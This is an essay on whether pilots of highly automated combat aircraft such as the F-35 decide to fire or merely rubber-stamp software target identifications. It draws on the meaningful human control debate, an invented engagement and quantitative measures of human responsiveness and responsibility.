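# Does the Pilot of a Highly Automated Combat Aircraft Decide to Fire, or Only Approve What the Machine Recommends?

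## From first contact to missile launch: the steps and the terms

A highly automated combat aircraft carries a pilot but relies on software for much of the work of finding, following and identifying other objects. The best-known example is the F-35, a single-seat fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds and twelve nations fly. Its sensors and datalinks (radio links that carry data between aircraft, ships and ground stations) feed a computer, which displays the result as symbols on a screen. The pilot then launches the missile or drops the bomb, an act called weapon release. This is usually considered the moment when a human decides to use force, but software may by then have settled most of what the pilot would need to judge, in which case the release is closer to an approval than to a decision.

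Software is doing more of the work of identifying targets. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported a test flight in Nevada in which an AI model resolved ambiguities among radio and radar emitters and put its own identification on the pilot's display. The company says this was the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight. According to The Jerusalem Post, the pilot will still review the output and carry full responsibility for the final decision. According to Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026), a human would for now remain "in the loop". Both assurances concern who acts last, but they don't cover how much that person has worked out before acting, which depends on what happens in the minutes before the launch.

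### Why the pilot depends on instruments

In *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study for a Washington defence institute, Stillion (2015) puts the effective range of human eyesight in air combat at about 2 nautical miles. A pilot looking straight at an aircraft can see it from farther away, but sharp central vision covers a cone only about 2 degrees wide. Without a cue to where the other aircraft is, the pilot will probably miss it until it is close enough to see with peripheral vision.

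For about fifty years this limit shaped how pilots fought. By the mid-1960s fighters carried radars that could detect and track a target at 15 nautical miles or more, along with the first missiles that could, in theory, hit it from beyond visual range. Stillion compiled a database of more than 1,450 aerial victories since 1965 and found that most modern engagements began before the aircraft were within sight of each other.

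At such distances the pilot cannot see the other aircraft and knows it only from cockpit displays and reports from other crews and controllers. The pilot can check this information by comparing instruments or asking someone who has different ones. The pilot can also fly closer to look, but risks being shot down.

### One engagement, step by step

Little has been published about F-35 air combat. In March 2026 the Israeli Air Force announced that one of its F-35s had shot down an Iranian Yak-130, a light combat aircraft. It was the F-35's first claimed kill of a crewed aircraft, and the air force disclosed no further details (Jennings, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). This section therefore uses an invented engagement, with procedures taken from published US manuals.

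Suppose an F-35 pilot leads a patrol off a coast during a war between two states. A controller in a radar aircraft well behind the patrol watches the same airspace. Enemy fighters operate in the area, and airliners still use a route nearby. The rules of engagement are a force's orders on when and against what its members may use weapons. Here they allow an attack beyond visual range on any enemy military aircraft, but only after positive identification, which means identifying the aircraft with the degree of certainty the rules require.

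A contact appears about 60 nautical miles away, heading toward the patrol. This distance is realistic. The ALSSA Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), the manual the US services share for talking to fighters, sets 60 nautical miles as the default distance at which a pilot or controller announces that a group of aircraft has come within tactical range.

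Software usually commands the F-35's radar to detect and track targets with little or no involvement by the pilot, according to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*. Sometimes the controller may see the contact first. The ALSSA Center gives the controller priority on the radio in the opening phase of an intercept, on the principle that whoever has the best awareness should speak first.

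The aircraft's software then combines measurements from several sensors and datalinks, a process called sensor fusion, to form a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The pilot sees each track as one symbol on a map-like display. In the F-35, a yellow square marks a suspect, a green circle a friend and a red diamond a foe, according to Skaff (2013), Lockheed Martin's principal engineer for the jet's cockpit interface. The contact at 60 miles starts as a yellow square.

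Combat identification means working out what an object is and whose side it is on. The US military's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a dictionary of the one-word calls that crews use on the radio, doubles as an inventory of the clues:

- PAINT: the contact answers an electronic interrogation with the correct code, which points to a friend.
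- PRINT: a sensor recognises the type of aircraft without any cooperation from it.
- OUTLAW: the contact comes from a place of origin that counts against it under the rules of engagement.
- RIDER and GOPHER: an unknown contact keeps to the safe-passage procedures, or departs from them.

Any of these can mislead. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, and an airliner can take off from an airfield that enemy fighters also use. Skaff writes that the F-35's software identifies contacts automatically from all the onboard sensors and the datalinks. In the invented engagement, the software works on the contact for a while, then changes the yellow square to a red diamond without any action by the pilot.

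Declaration is the step that labels a track hostile, friendly or neutral. US military radio terms are more precise here than ordinary speech. A BOGEY is a contact of unknown identity. A BANDIT meets the local criteria for positive identification as an enemy, but the term does not authorise an attack. A HOSTILE is an enemy on which the rules of engagement authorise clearance to fire. The entry for HOSTILE includes a warning not to confuse the spoken word with the datalink identification of the same name. The red diamond is thus closer to BANDIT, since it concerns what the object is, while the spoken HOSTILE also covers what the pilot may do about it.

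The source of the declaration varies. The pilot can ask the controller for it by calling DECLARE, and the controller answers with the contact's position, altitude, direction and label. These requests rank fourth of six in the ALSSA Center's order of radio priorities, behind emergencies and warnings of attack, so they may have to wait in a busy fight. When two stations on the datalink hold different identities for the same track, their operators resolve the conflict by voice. But the manual also allows the datalink identity to serve as the declaration if the rules of engagement and special instructions permit it. How much anyone has to think about a contact's identity before a missile is fired therefore depends on orders as well as on the aircraft.

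The pilot has about 20 seconds to choose after the symbol turns red. After that, the contact may be able to shoot first, and the pilot will have to turn away. If both aircraft fly at 500 knots, they close by five or six miles in those 20 seconds. The pilot has time to make one DECLARE request and get an answer, but probably not to dispute it.

Other people have already narrowed the pilot's choice. Authority to begin an intercept comes from the combatant commander, the senior officer for the region, who can delegate it to a mission commander, a flight leader or the controller. Planners set the criteria for an intercept before take-off, such as the range or type of enemy aircraft. In this engagement the pilot holds that authority and has used it.

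The pilot selects a radar-guided missile and announces the contact as TARGETED, which tells everyone else that this pilot has taken responsibility for it. Under the procedure, the controller replies only if the call conflicts with the controller's own picture. This is efficient, but the pilot can't tell whether a silent controller has checked and agrees or has missed the call.

The pilot controls weapon release. Under the ALSSA Center's manual, a fighter pilot who determines that a group is hostile may fire once the conditions in the rules of engagement are met. "Determines" can describe a pilot who has weighed the evidence or one who has only read the colour of a symbol. The pilot then fires and calls FOX THREE, the term for launching a missile that carries its own radar.

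The missile can receive updates from the aircraft over a datalink for the first part of its flight, and later guides itself by its own radar. Brevity codes mark these stages. HUSKY and PITBULL report that the missile has come within range for two modes of its radar, and CHEAPSHOT reports that the datalink ended before the missile went active. An order to cease fire or break off the engagement prevents further shots, but missiles already in flight continue to their targets. The US military lists an emergency order, HOLD FIRE, to destroy missiles in flight, but it can help only if someone has the means to destroy them. A pilot who begins to doubt the target after launch should therefore assume that the missile can't be stopped.

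What the object at 60 miles really was, the example leaves open.

### How an older fighter divided the work

In an older fighter, the steps are the same, but the pilot does more of them mentally. Skaff writes that each sensor had its own display and control panel, and the pilot combined the information. Pilots spent "precious minutes" setting up radar scans and adjusting tilt and gain while watching several displays, according to *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development and Verification*, a paper by Lockheed Martin engineers.

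A weapon systems officer from the Strike Eagle, a two-seat fighter, described the job to Skaff. The officer scanned three displays, one each for radar, electronic warfare and the datalink, then built a mental picture and described it to the pilot. Meanwhile, the officers in the flight's four aircraft used the radio to compare what they saw.

The pilot of an F-16, an older single-seat fighter, would see the same contact as a radar return on one screen and a datalink mark that may be on another. The pilot has to work out whether the two marks are the same aircraft before asking what that aircraft is. Scott McLaren, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who used to fly the F-16, told Laird (2018), in *The F-35 and Data Fusion*, that building a good picture took almost all of a notional ten-minute engagement, against less than a minute in the F-35. Each radio exchange disrupted the mental picture, and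 even the best pilots lost pieces of it.

All of these accounts come from the manufacturer's own people, and the times McLaren gives in minutes are illustrative rather than measured. The contrast in cockpit layout does not depend on them, but it is less sharp than it sounds. Skaff notes that many later fighters of the older generation already show data from several sensors on one display and in some cases match up the tracks.

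The F-16 pilot who fired at a distant contact had to form some view of what it was, because no software in the cockpit would do it. Because the pilot had to combine the radar and datalink information, he or she would also tend to notice when the two disagreed. The pilot's view could still be wrong. Skaff recalls flying, as a new F-16 pilot, against fighters that had just received a datalink showing every track on top of the radar display. The joke afterwards was that their crews "died with more SA [situational awareness] than anyone", because they had fixated on the cluttered display and forgotten the fight outside the canopy.

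McLaren's case for the F-35 is that pilots can now give tactics the attention they once gave to building a picture of the situation. This is a gain, and it may well improve their judgement about whether and how to attack. But they have that attention available because they no longer do the work through which they used to judge a contact's identity.

### In, on and out of the loop

The standard terms for a human's role in an automated process refer to a loop. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) defines them generally: a human in the loop is directly involved in the process, a human on the loop oversees a process that runs by itself, and a human off or out of the loop is absent from it. Human Rights Watch applied the terms to weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the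 oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. US policy has its own categories, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compares with these.

In these terms, the pilot in the invented engagement is in the loop at release, because no missile leaves the aircraft unless the pilot acts. During detection and tracking, the pilot is at most on the loop, able to step in but seldom with any reason to. The symbol changed from a yellow square to a red diamond without the pilot's involvement. Once the missile's own radar guides it, the pilot is out of the loop. A single engagement can contain all three arrangements, so the statement that an F-35 keeps a human in the loop is true but not very informative.

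Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The same reasoning can apply to in-the-loop weapons, since a person may give the command that a weapon needs and still have almost no basis for giving it.

### Judging what it is, and judging whether to attack

The question of whether the pilot decides to fire combines two others, whether the pilot judges what the object is and whether the pilot judges if it should be attacked. The radio codes already separate these, since BANDIT identifies the object but leaves open whether to attack it.

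A pilot may decide whether to fire without judging what the target is. In the 20 seconds described earlier, the pilot might accept the red diamond after a glance and spend the remaining time on other considerations. The patrol is short of missiles, and a larger raid may be coming. The contact has begun a slow turn, perhaps toward home, and behind it is a border that the rules of engagement forbid the pilot to fire across. Whether the pilot then fires or holds, the reasons are the pilot's own, and another pilot might have weighed them differently. This is a decision by any ordinary standard. But the pilot has not checked the contact's identity, and if it is an airliner, the pilot weighed everything else on the false assumption that it was an enemy fighter.

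The reverse is also possible. A pilot with orders to engage every enemy aircraft that crosses a certain line might question the controller closely about a contact's identity and then have nothing left to decide. The call SHOOT directs a pilot to fire at a contact without making that pilot responsible for targeting it. A wingman who simply obeys the call relies on someone else both to identify the contact and to decide whether to fire.

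In practice the two judgements can affect each other. A slow turn that makes the pilot wonder whether an attack is worthwhile might also be an airliner following its route, and a pilot thinking hard about the first possibility may happen to notice the second. This can happen only if the evidence is visible to the pilot and the pilot notices it before the 20 seconds run out.

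## What separates a decision from a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approver whose approval does not depend on whether the recommendation is right. A clerk who signs every form without reading it will also sign a forged one. Similarly, a pilot is a rubber stamp if they would have fired at the red diamond on the display whatever object it represented. Even a careful pilot can be a rubber stamp, because the display may show the same symbol for an enemy fighter and for an airliner that the software has misidentified. A pilot with no other way to tell them apart will fire at both.

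Since 2013, diplomats, campaigners and philosophers have debated this kind of approval under the heading of meaningful human control, the demand that humans play a substantial role in using force, not a nominal one. They have not settled what that requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force.

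### The person, the button and the light

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In that note, the ministry described moving from an aircraft that reports its contacts to a supervisor to one that fires using its own sensor data as only a small technical step. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a bare promise of human control could cover a weapon that does everything else by itself.

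Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon, and must know why the system proposed the particular object as a target. Second, a human must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

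A few months later, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example that almost every later writer has used, in which a person in the loop presses a fire button every time a light comes on. This person performs a positive act and could be held to account for it, but has no information beyond the light. The paper also explains how the light might come on for the wrong object. Some artillery munitions search an area for the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, which a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match. Article 36 calls this kind of signature a proxy indicator, a measurable sign that stands in for the property that matters. The clues that fighter crews use for combat identification, such as a contact's place of origin, are also proxy indicators.

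In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting in April 2016, Roff and Moyes base the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that pressing "fire" on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. They list what strengthens control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. On this view control comes in degrees, and Roff and Moyes treat how much is enough as a political question.

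Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how armed forces already use weapons. They agree that a person in a room who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up has control that is "far from meaningful". They contrast this person with a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds, sensors and processors supply all the information, and a computer guides the missile afterwards. They hold that the pilot still has meaningful human control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

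They draw three components from such cases: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon. They reject a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of researchers, which would require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They point out that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

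That is a fair objection to the stricter standard, but the method behind it has a weakness. Horowitz and Scharre treat any definition that would exclude today's uncontroversial weapons as impractical, so they assume from the start that today's fighter pilot has control. Their description also assumes that the pilot makes the judgement. Another pilot with the same radar, missile and distance might fire whenever a symbol turns red and the rules permit it, like the person with the bulb. Horowitz and Scharre show that a launch beyond visual range can be a decision, but whether a given launch is one depends on what the pilot did with the information.

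*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US statement to UN talks that an operator can control a weapon while exercising little if any judgement. The delegation's example was an operator who has control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button reflexively to approve the strikes it recommends. US policy accordingly asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The delegation added that automation can itself put human judgement into practice, which would allow people to make some of the judgements long before the flight.

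The campaigners have since shifted their focus from how weapons are fired to how targets are recommended. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They object even when a person approves every attack, because they see a pattern of more attacks with little human evaluation of each.

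### Tracking and tracing

Unlike these papers, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), offers a theory of what control is, built from the literature on free will. It starts from "guidance control", a concept from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help, accept that this is a reason to go out, and still be unable to go. The agoraphobic lacks guidance control because the mechanism that keeps them inside, though part of their own mind, doesn't respond to that reason.

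Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one mind to a whole arrangement of people, software and weapons, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To spell this out they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief must follow the truth across possible situations. Applied to the contact at 60 miles, the test has two parts:

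- If the contact were an enemy fighter, the method of identification would lead the pilot to believe that it was.
- If it were not an enemy fighter, the same method would not lead the pilot to believe that it was.

Being right is therefore not enough. In one of their examples, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies and makes no mistakes. But it relies on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf. Software that identified enemy fighters by the airfield they came from could also have a faultless record, but it would mistake an airliner that took off from the same airfield for an enemy fighter.

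The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) restates the condition as requiring this person to be able to understand what the system can do and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does. The usual illustration is a drunk driver, who cannot drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because they earlier chose to drink.

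Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give an aviation case. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to it. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would permit the right manoeuvre, but did not, may be responsible for a collision he or she could no longer prevent. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that checking, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may lie with that person.

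### Where the accounts disagree about a cockpit

Suppose the pilot in the invented engagement glances at the red diamond, accepts it and fires. This is not yet meaningful control under Article 36's requirements, because the pilot cannot tell from a colour why the software chose it. The pilot would need access to the grounds, such as the type of emitter or the missing transponder reply. The same action may well satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, who require sufficient information to ensure that the attack is lawful. Where the rules of engagement accept a datalink identity as a declaration, a pilot could argue that reading the symbol supplies that information.

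On the Delft account, the pilot's knowledge may not be decisive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the relevant reasons must belong to humans, who may be designers, programmers or policy-makers. An arrangement could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the pilot approves everything, provided the software tracks the right properties and someone upstream understands it and answers for it. Even a conscientious pilot could be part of an arrangement that lacks such control, because the software has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as snow in the background of an image.

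Part of this disagreement is about what humans are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted early that people used "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions and over individual attacks. Whether the pilot decides to fire is a narrower question than any of these. An attack can be under human control even if the pilot didn't decide on it, just as a prison officer can carry out a sentence that other people decided.

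### What a pilot needs in order to decide

Together, the accounts give five conditions for saying that the pilot decided: authority to refuse, relevant information, time and attention, an understanding of the system's limits, and responsiveness to error.

Authority to refuse is the easiest to establish, since it depends on orders and on the design of the controls. A fighter pilot with permission to engage normally has this authority, unlike a person told to press a button whenever a bulb lights up. But authority alone guarantees little. If a squadron demands an explanation for every refusal and never for an approval, the pilot can still refuse, but refusing is harder than approving.

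Information is relevant if it would have looked different had the recommendation been wrong. A second screen that repeats the same fused track fails this test, because the two screens agree whether or not the track is right. A report from a controller with a separate radar may pass, unless they took the contact's identity from the same datalink.

Kozlovski discusses what follows when such information is missing, using the case of Herbert, an HR executive who rejects a job applicant because an accredited but opaque system recommends it. Herbert has good reason to believe the system is unbiased, but it is discriminating against her. He knows he is rejecting an application but is in no position to know he is discriminating, so, on the argument Kozlovski reports, he cannot be directly to blame for the discrimination. He can't explain it either, and in effect passes on the system's verdict. A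 pilot who fires at a misidentified airliner likewise knows he or she is launching a missile but has no way of knowing what the target really is.

A veto is useful only if the pilot has time to check the target. If an aircraft fires at every red diamond unless the pilot presses a cancel switch within a tenth of a second, the pilot may have full authority, all the evidence on the screen and a working switch. But no human can read a display and press a switch that fast, so the aircraft attacks the same objects it would attack without the switch. With two minutes, the pilot could question the controller and compare instruments. The time needed depends on how long the available check takes. In the invented engagement, the pilot can make one DECLARE call and get an answer within the 20 seconds, provided the controller is free.

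The pilot must also have attention to spare. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper mainly about self-driving cars, argues that merely having an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a requirement. It points out that the operator may have limited knowledge and little time to decide, and that the way information is presented can bias them.

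A pilot who understands the system's limits knows when to use that time. If the pilot knows that the software tends to confuse two types of aircraft when it sees them head-on, they can check those cases and accept the rest. A pilot without such knowledge has to trust every label or doubt every label. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether a person needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the theory leaves this vague on purpose. For a pilot, knowing how the system typically behaves seems enough, as long as that includes knowing the situations in which it fails.

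A pilot can meet all of these conditions and still approve every recommendation out of habit. Responsiveness to error therefore has to be a separate condition. It concerns how the pilot uses what the other conditions provide, and it is the only one that can be expressed as a number.

### Responsiveness as a number

Responsiveness is the rate at which a person approves correct recommendations minus the rate at which the same person approves wrong ones:

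Responsiveness = P(release | correct recommendation) − P(release | wrong recommendation)

A value of 1 means that the pilot approves every correct recommendation and no wrong one. A value of 0 means that the pilot is a rubber stamp, equally likely to fire whether the recommendation is correct or wrong. A negative value means that the pilot is more likely to fire when the recommendation is wrong.

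Suppose the software recommends an attack 1,000 times and is wrong 20 times. One pilot approves all 1,000 recommendations. A second checks the evidence and approves 970 of the 980 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. A third also approves 975, but picks the 25 to refuse at random.

| | Approves everything | Checks | Refuses 25 at random (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations approved, of 980 | 980 | 970 | 955.5 |
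| Wrong recommendations approved, of 20 | 20 | 5 | 19.5 |
| Overall approval rate | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| P(release given correct) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| P(release given wrong) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| Responsiveness | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |

The pilots approve either 100 percent or 97.5 percent of the software's recommendations, and the pilot who checks has the same approval rate as the pilot who refuses at random. An inspector who looked only at these rates might conclude that the pilots all do much the same thing. Wrong recommendations make up 2 percent of the total, so even a complete change in how a pilot treats them moves the overall rate by no more than two percentage points.

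Counting correct outcomes is of little help in comparing blanket approval with checking. Blanket approval gives the right result in 980 cases of 1,000, and checking gives it in 985 (970 justified launches and 15 justified refusals). The net gain of five combines 15 fewer attacks on the wrong object with 10 enemy aircraft that the pilot let go, any of which might shoot at someone else. Judging whether that exchange is worth making requires weighing the harm from each kind of mistake, which responsiveness leaves out.

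The two rates in the formula correspond to the two parts of the tracking test, applied to the pilot's action instead of the pilot's belief. The rates are averages over many cases, though, while the question about a single launch is whether this pilot would have held fire if this recommendation had been wrong. Combat records seldom show that, but testers can get closer to an answer by giving pilots deliberately wrong recommendations in a simulator.

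A recommendation can be wrong about what the object is or about whether to attack it, and a pilot may respond well to one kind of error and not at all to the other. For example, a pilot who accepts every label the machine assigns but holds fire near a border has a responsiveness of 0 on identity and perhaps a high responsiveness on the rules about where to shoot.

### Measuring the human share with information theory

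Engineers have tried another way to put a number on the human's part. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ask how responsible a person is when all the information about an event arrives through an automated system. Let X be the human's choice of action and Y the system's classification. Their measure of the human's causal responsibility is

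Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X), with H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X) is the Shannon entropy of the human's choice. It measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about that choice when they know only how often the human makes each one. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows Y, the system's classification. If the human always follows the system, knowing Y removes all the uncertainty and the human's responsibility is 0. If the human's choices are unrelated to the system's output, knowing Y removes none of it and the responsibility is 1.

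The measure needs a system whose output varies, so suppose the software also labels another 1,000 contacts as non-hostile, and all three pilots leave those alone. The pilot who approves everything then has a responsibility of 0. The pilot who checks and the pilot who refuses 25 recommendations at random both score about 0.08, because the formula doesn't account for whether the system was right. A pilot who ignored the display and tossed a coin would score 1. The measure thus gives the human's independent share in the outcome, as Douer and Meyer intended, but judging whether that share did any good also requires measuring responsiveness.

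Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv. Each student played a quality inspector and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was sound or defective. Sound and defective items overlapped in length, and 40 percent of the items were defective. A red or green square showed the system's classification. Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half saw easier ones. Every student worked with two systems, one right in 69 percent of cases and the other in 87 percent. For each combination of task difficulty and system accuracy, Douer and Meyer calculated the share a rational user would contribute and compared it with what the students did.

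| Student's own ability | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Low | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| High | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 47% | 60% |

As the model predicted, the students contributed less when the system was better and more when they were better themselves. The large gap is in the second row, where students with poor information and a good system should have followed it almost always but overruled it far too often. Together, these students and the system performed worse than the system alone.

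A second experiment with 30 students repeated that condition and found nearly the same share, 43 percent. It also paired weak students with a system whose threshold was set differently, so that it caught almost every defect but flagged so many sound items that a red square was right only about half the time. The students relied on this system much less, and their share rose to 85 percent, compared with a predicted 73. Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. A correlation that high means the conditions fell roughly in the predicted order and spacing, but it doesn't rule out large errors, and in two conditions the students contributed some 30 points too much.

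The second row is troubling for pilots because a pilot who knows a distant contact only through the fused track has no independent view of it, whereas the students at least saw the rectangle for themselves. In the model, the rational share of a person with nothing to add falls toward zero. Putting such a person in the loop and urging vigilance could produce more interventions and worse results. In their original paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer concluded that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading. They also acknowledged that the model is limited because it assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of the abilities of human and machine, and takes no account of time. None of this exactly fits a pilot with 20 seconds and an enemy who adapts.

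### The rubber-stamp argument

The case against calling the pilot's launch a decision can now take the form of an argument:

1. The pilot cannot check the identification.
2. The pilot would not have time to check it anyway.
3. The pilot almost always accepts it.
4. Accepting a recommendation in this way is not deciding.
5. So the pilot does not decide to fire, and only approves what the machine recommends.

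There are serious objections to each of these claims. Those about checking, time and acceptance are factual and may be true of one aircraft or mission but not another, while the claim that accepting a recommendation is not deciding is conceptual.

#### Trust in a reliable instrument

People often make decisions using instruments they can't check. A pilot in cloud can't see the ground and relies on the altimeter, but still decides where to fly. If the identification software has a good record, it is reasonable to accept its output. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* takes a similar view, and its subtitle offers "Meaningful Human Certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. It treats the dispute as a question of how to divide roles between people and machines, which requires engineers to know the strengths and limits of both.

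The extreme case of this reply is a pilot who approves every recommendation from software that has never been wrong and never will be. Nobody can calculate this pilot's responsiveness, because there are no wrong recommendations on which to measure the second rate. Any refusal would be a mistake. The pilot may be a rubber stamp, in that he or she would also have approved a wrong recommendation, but this does no harm. Whether the pilot contributes to the identification is a separate question from whether the identification is right, as the weak students with the good system also showed.

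But pilots can learn from experience how far to trust an altimeter, because a wrong altitude tends to become apparent when the runway appears too early or too late. A pilot who fires at a contact 40 miles away may never find out what it was, so the grounds for trusting identification software must come mostly from other people's tests, under conditions that may not match the present ones. On this reply, the pilot can reasonably accept the label but has not judged what the object is.

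#### Choices that humans made earlier

Much of the thinking took place before the twenty seconds began. Commanders wrote the rules of engagement, planners set the criteria for an intercept, and engineers chose how much evidence the software needs before it turns a symbol red. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human at the end of the process can be "ornamental rather than meaningful", and describes models that spread control over a system's whole life, from research and testing to use and evaluation. The tracing condition rests on a similar idea.

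These people, however, decided about kinds of cases. None of them judged the contact that is now 40 miles away, and if the software has misread it, their earlier deliberation will not correct the error. Horowitz and Scharre accept that operators may rely on decisions by other humans, but add that this does not mean "blind trust or abrogating moral judgment". The reply also changes the answer to the original question. If the planners and engineers made the decision, then humans did decide, but the pilot only carried the decision out.

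The reply is stronger when the pilot made the earlier choice. At the briefing, a pilot may decide to fire if the symbol turns red, the contact is off the airliner's route and the controller doesn't object, and to turn away otherwise. Following this plan in the air takes a second or two and might look like a reflex. But it carries out a decision the pilot had time to think about, much as the drunk driver's responsibility goes back to a choice made in the bar. The plan must include conditions that might not be met, though, because a pilot who plans to fire at every red diamond has only agreed in advance to approve what the machine recommends.

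#### A pilot who always agrees after checking

A pilot might receive 300 correct recommendations and approve each one only after asking the controller, looking for a transponder reply, and comparing the contact's path with the airliner's route. The log would show 300 approvals, just as it would for a pilot who checked nothing. The two pilots differ in what they would have done with a wrong recommendation, and nobody can learn that from a log that contains only correct ones.

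Frequent acceptance is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because anyone who judges well will often agree with a system that is usually right. Experiments can test how often people accept wrong recommendations, and whether a pilot who has checked 300 recommendations still checks the next one.

#### The choice whether to attack

Even a pilot who accepts the machine's identification without question may still have to weigh whether to attack, as the pilot in the invented engagement did with few missiles left and a larger raid possibly on its way. Kozlovski examines choices like this, in which the reasons neither show one option to be better nor make the two equally good. A standard example is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Kozlovski describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people in such situations can give themselves a reason for an option by committing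 to it. If that is right, the choice whether to fire can belong to the pilot more fully than any judgement about what the object is.

This reply is strongest against the claim that acceptance is not deciding, because a pilot who has accepted an identification has not yet decided to attack. It fails when orders leave the pilot nothing more to decide, and it is weaker when the software proposes the attack as well as the identification. In that case, responsiveness is of little help in finding out who decided. A tester can see whether the pilot notices a wrong identification, because the object either was an enemy fighter or was not. But where the reasons leave the attack itself open, neither approving nor rejecting it is an error. The tester would have to look at whether the pilot's choice changes when the missiles run low, the raid disappears or the contact turns for home.

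The reply also has a drawback when the identification is false. If the object was an airliner, the missile hit an airliner without anyone in the cockpit having considered whether to shoot one down.

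## What the F-35 settles before the pilot sees a target

A pilot can catch a mistake like that only if some sign of it reaches the cockpit. In the F-35, software combines most of the evidence about a contact before a symbol appears. Four Lockheed Martin engineers explained the process in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development and Verification*, a June 2018 conference paper. They described the aircraft at the end of its original development, so parts of their account may be out of date.

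Later changes are only partly public. Newer F-35s carry a hardware upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, which includes new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. *F-35 Lightning II*, a fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, describes the capability on this hardware as a "rehost" of what older aircraft already had. It also reports that the programme fielded no new combat capability that year. The basic process is therefore probably still the one from 2018, though engineers may have made undisclosed adjustments.

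### From measurements to a track

The F-35 has five sensor systems. Its radar measures the distance and direction of objects. An electronic warfare system picks up radar and radio signals and identifies the equipment that sent them. Six fixed infrared cameras cover every direction, and a steerable infrared camera magnifies whatever it points at. The fifth system handles communications and navigation and helps identify aircraft beyond visual range.

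Two datalinks add information from outside the aircraft. Many allied aircraft and ships use Link 16. The Multifunction Advanced Data Link connects the F-35s of one flight and carries more detail, including the accuracy of each track and the features that suggest its identity.

Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, illustrated the result with a sky containing 35 other aircraft, as Aviation Today reported. The infrared cameras might detect all 35, but only as sources of heat in certain directions. The electronic warfare system picks up 22, and the radar six. After fusion, the display shows where all 35 are and which are foes. Even if the 22 and the six don't overlap, the jet's own sensors detect the remaining seven only as heat. Their distance and identity must come largely from other aircraft, yet the display shows them as finished symbols too.

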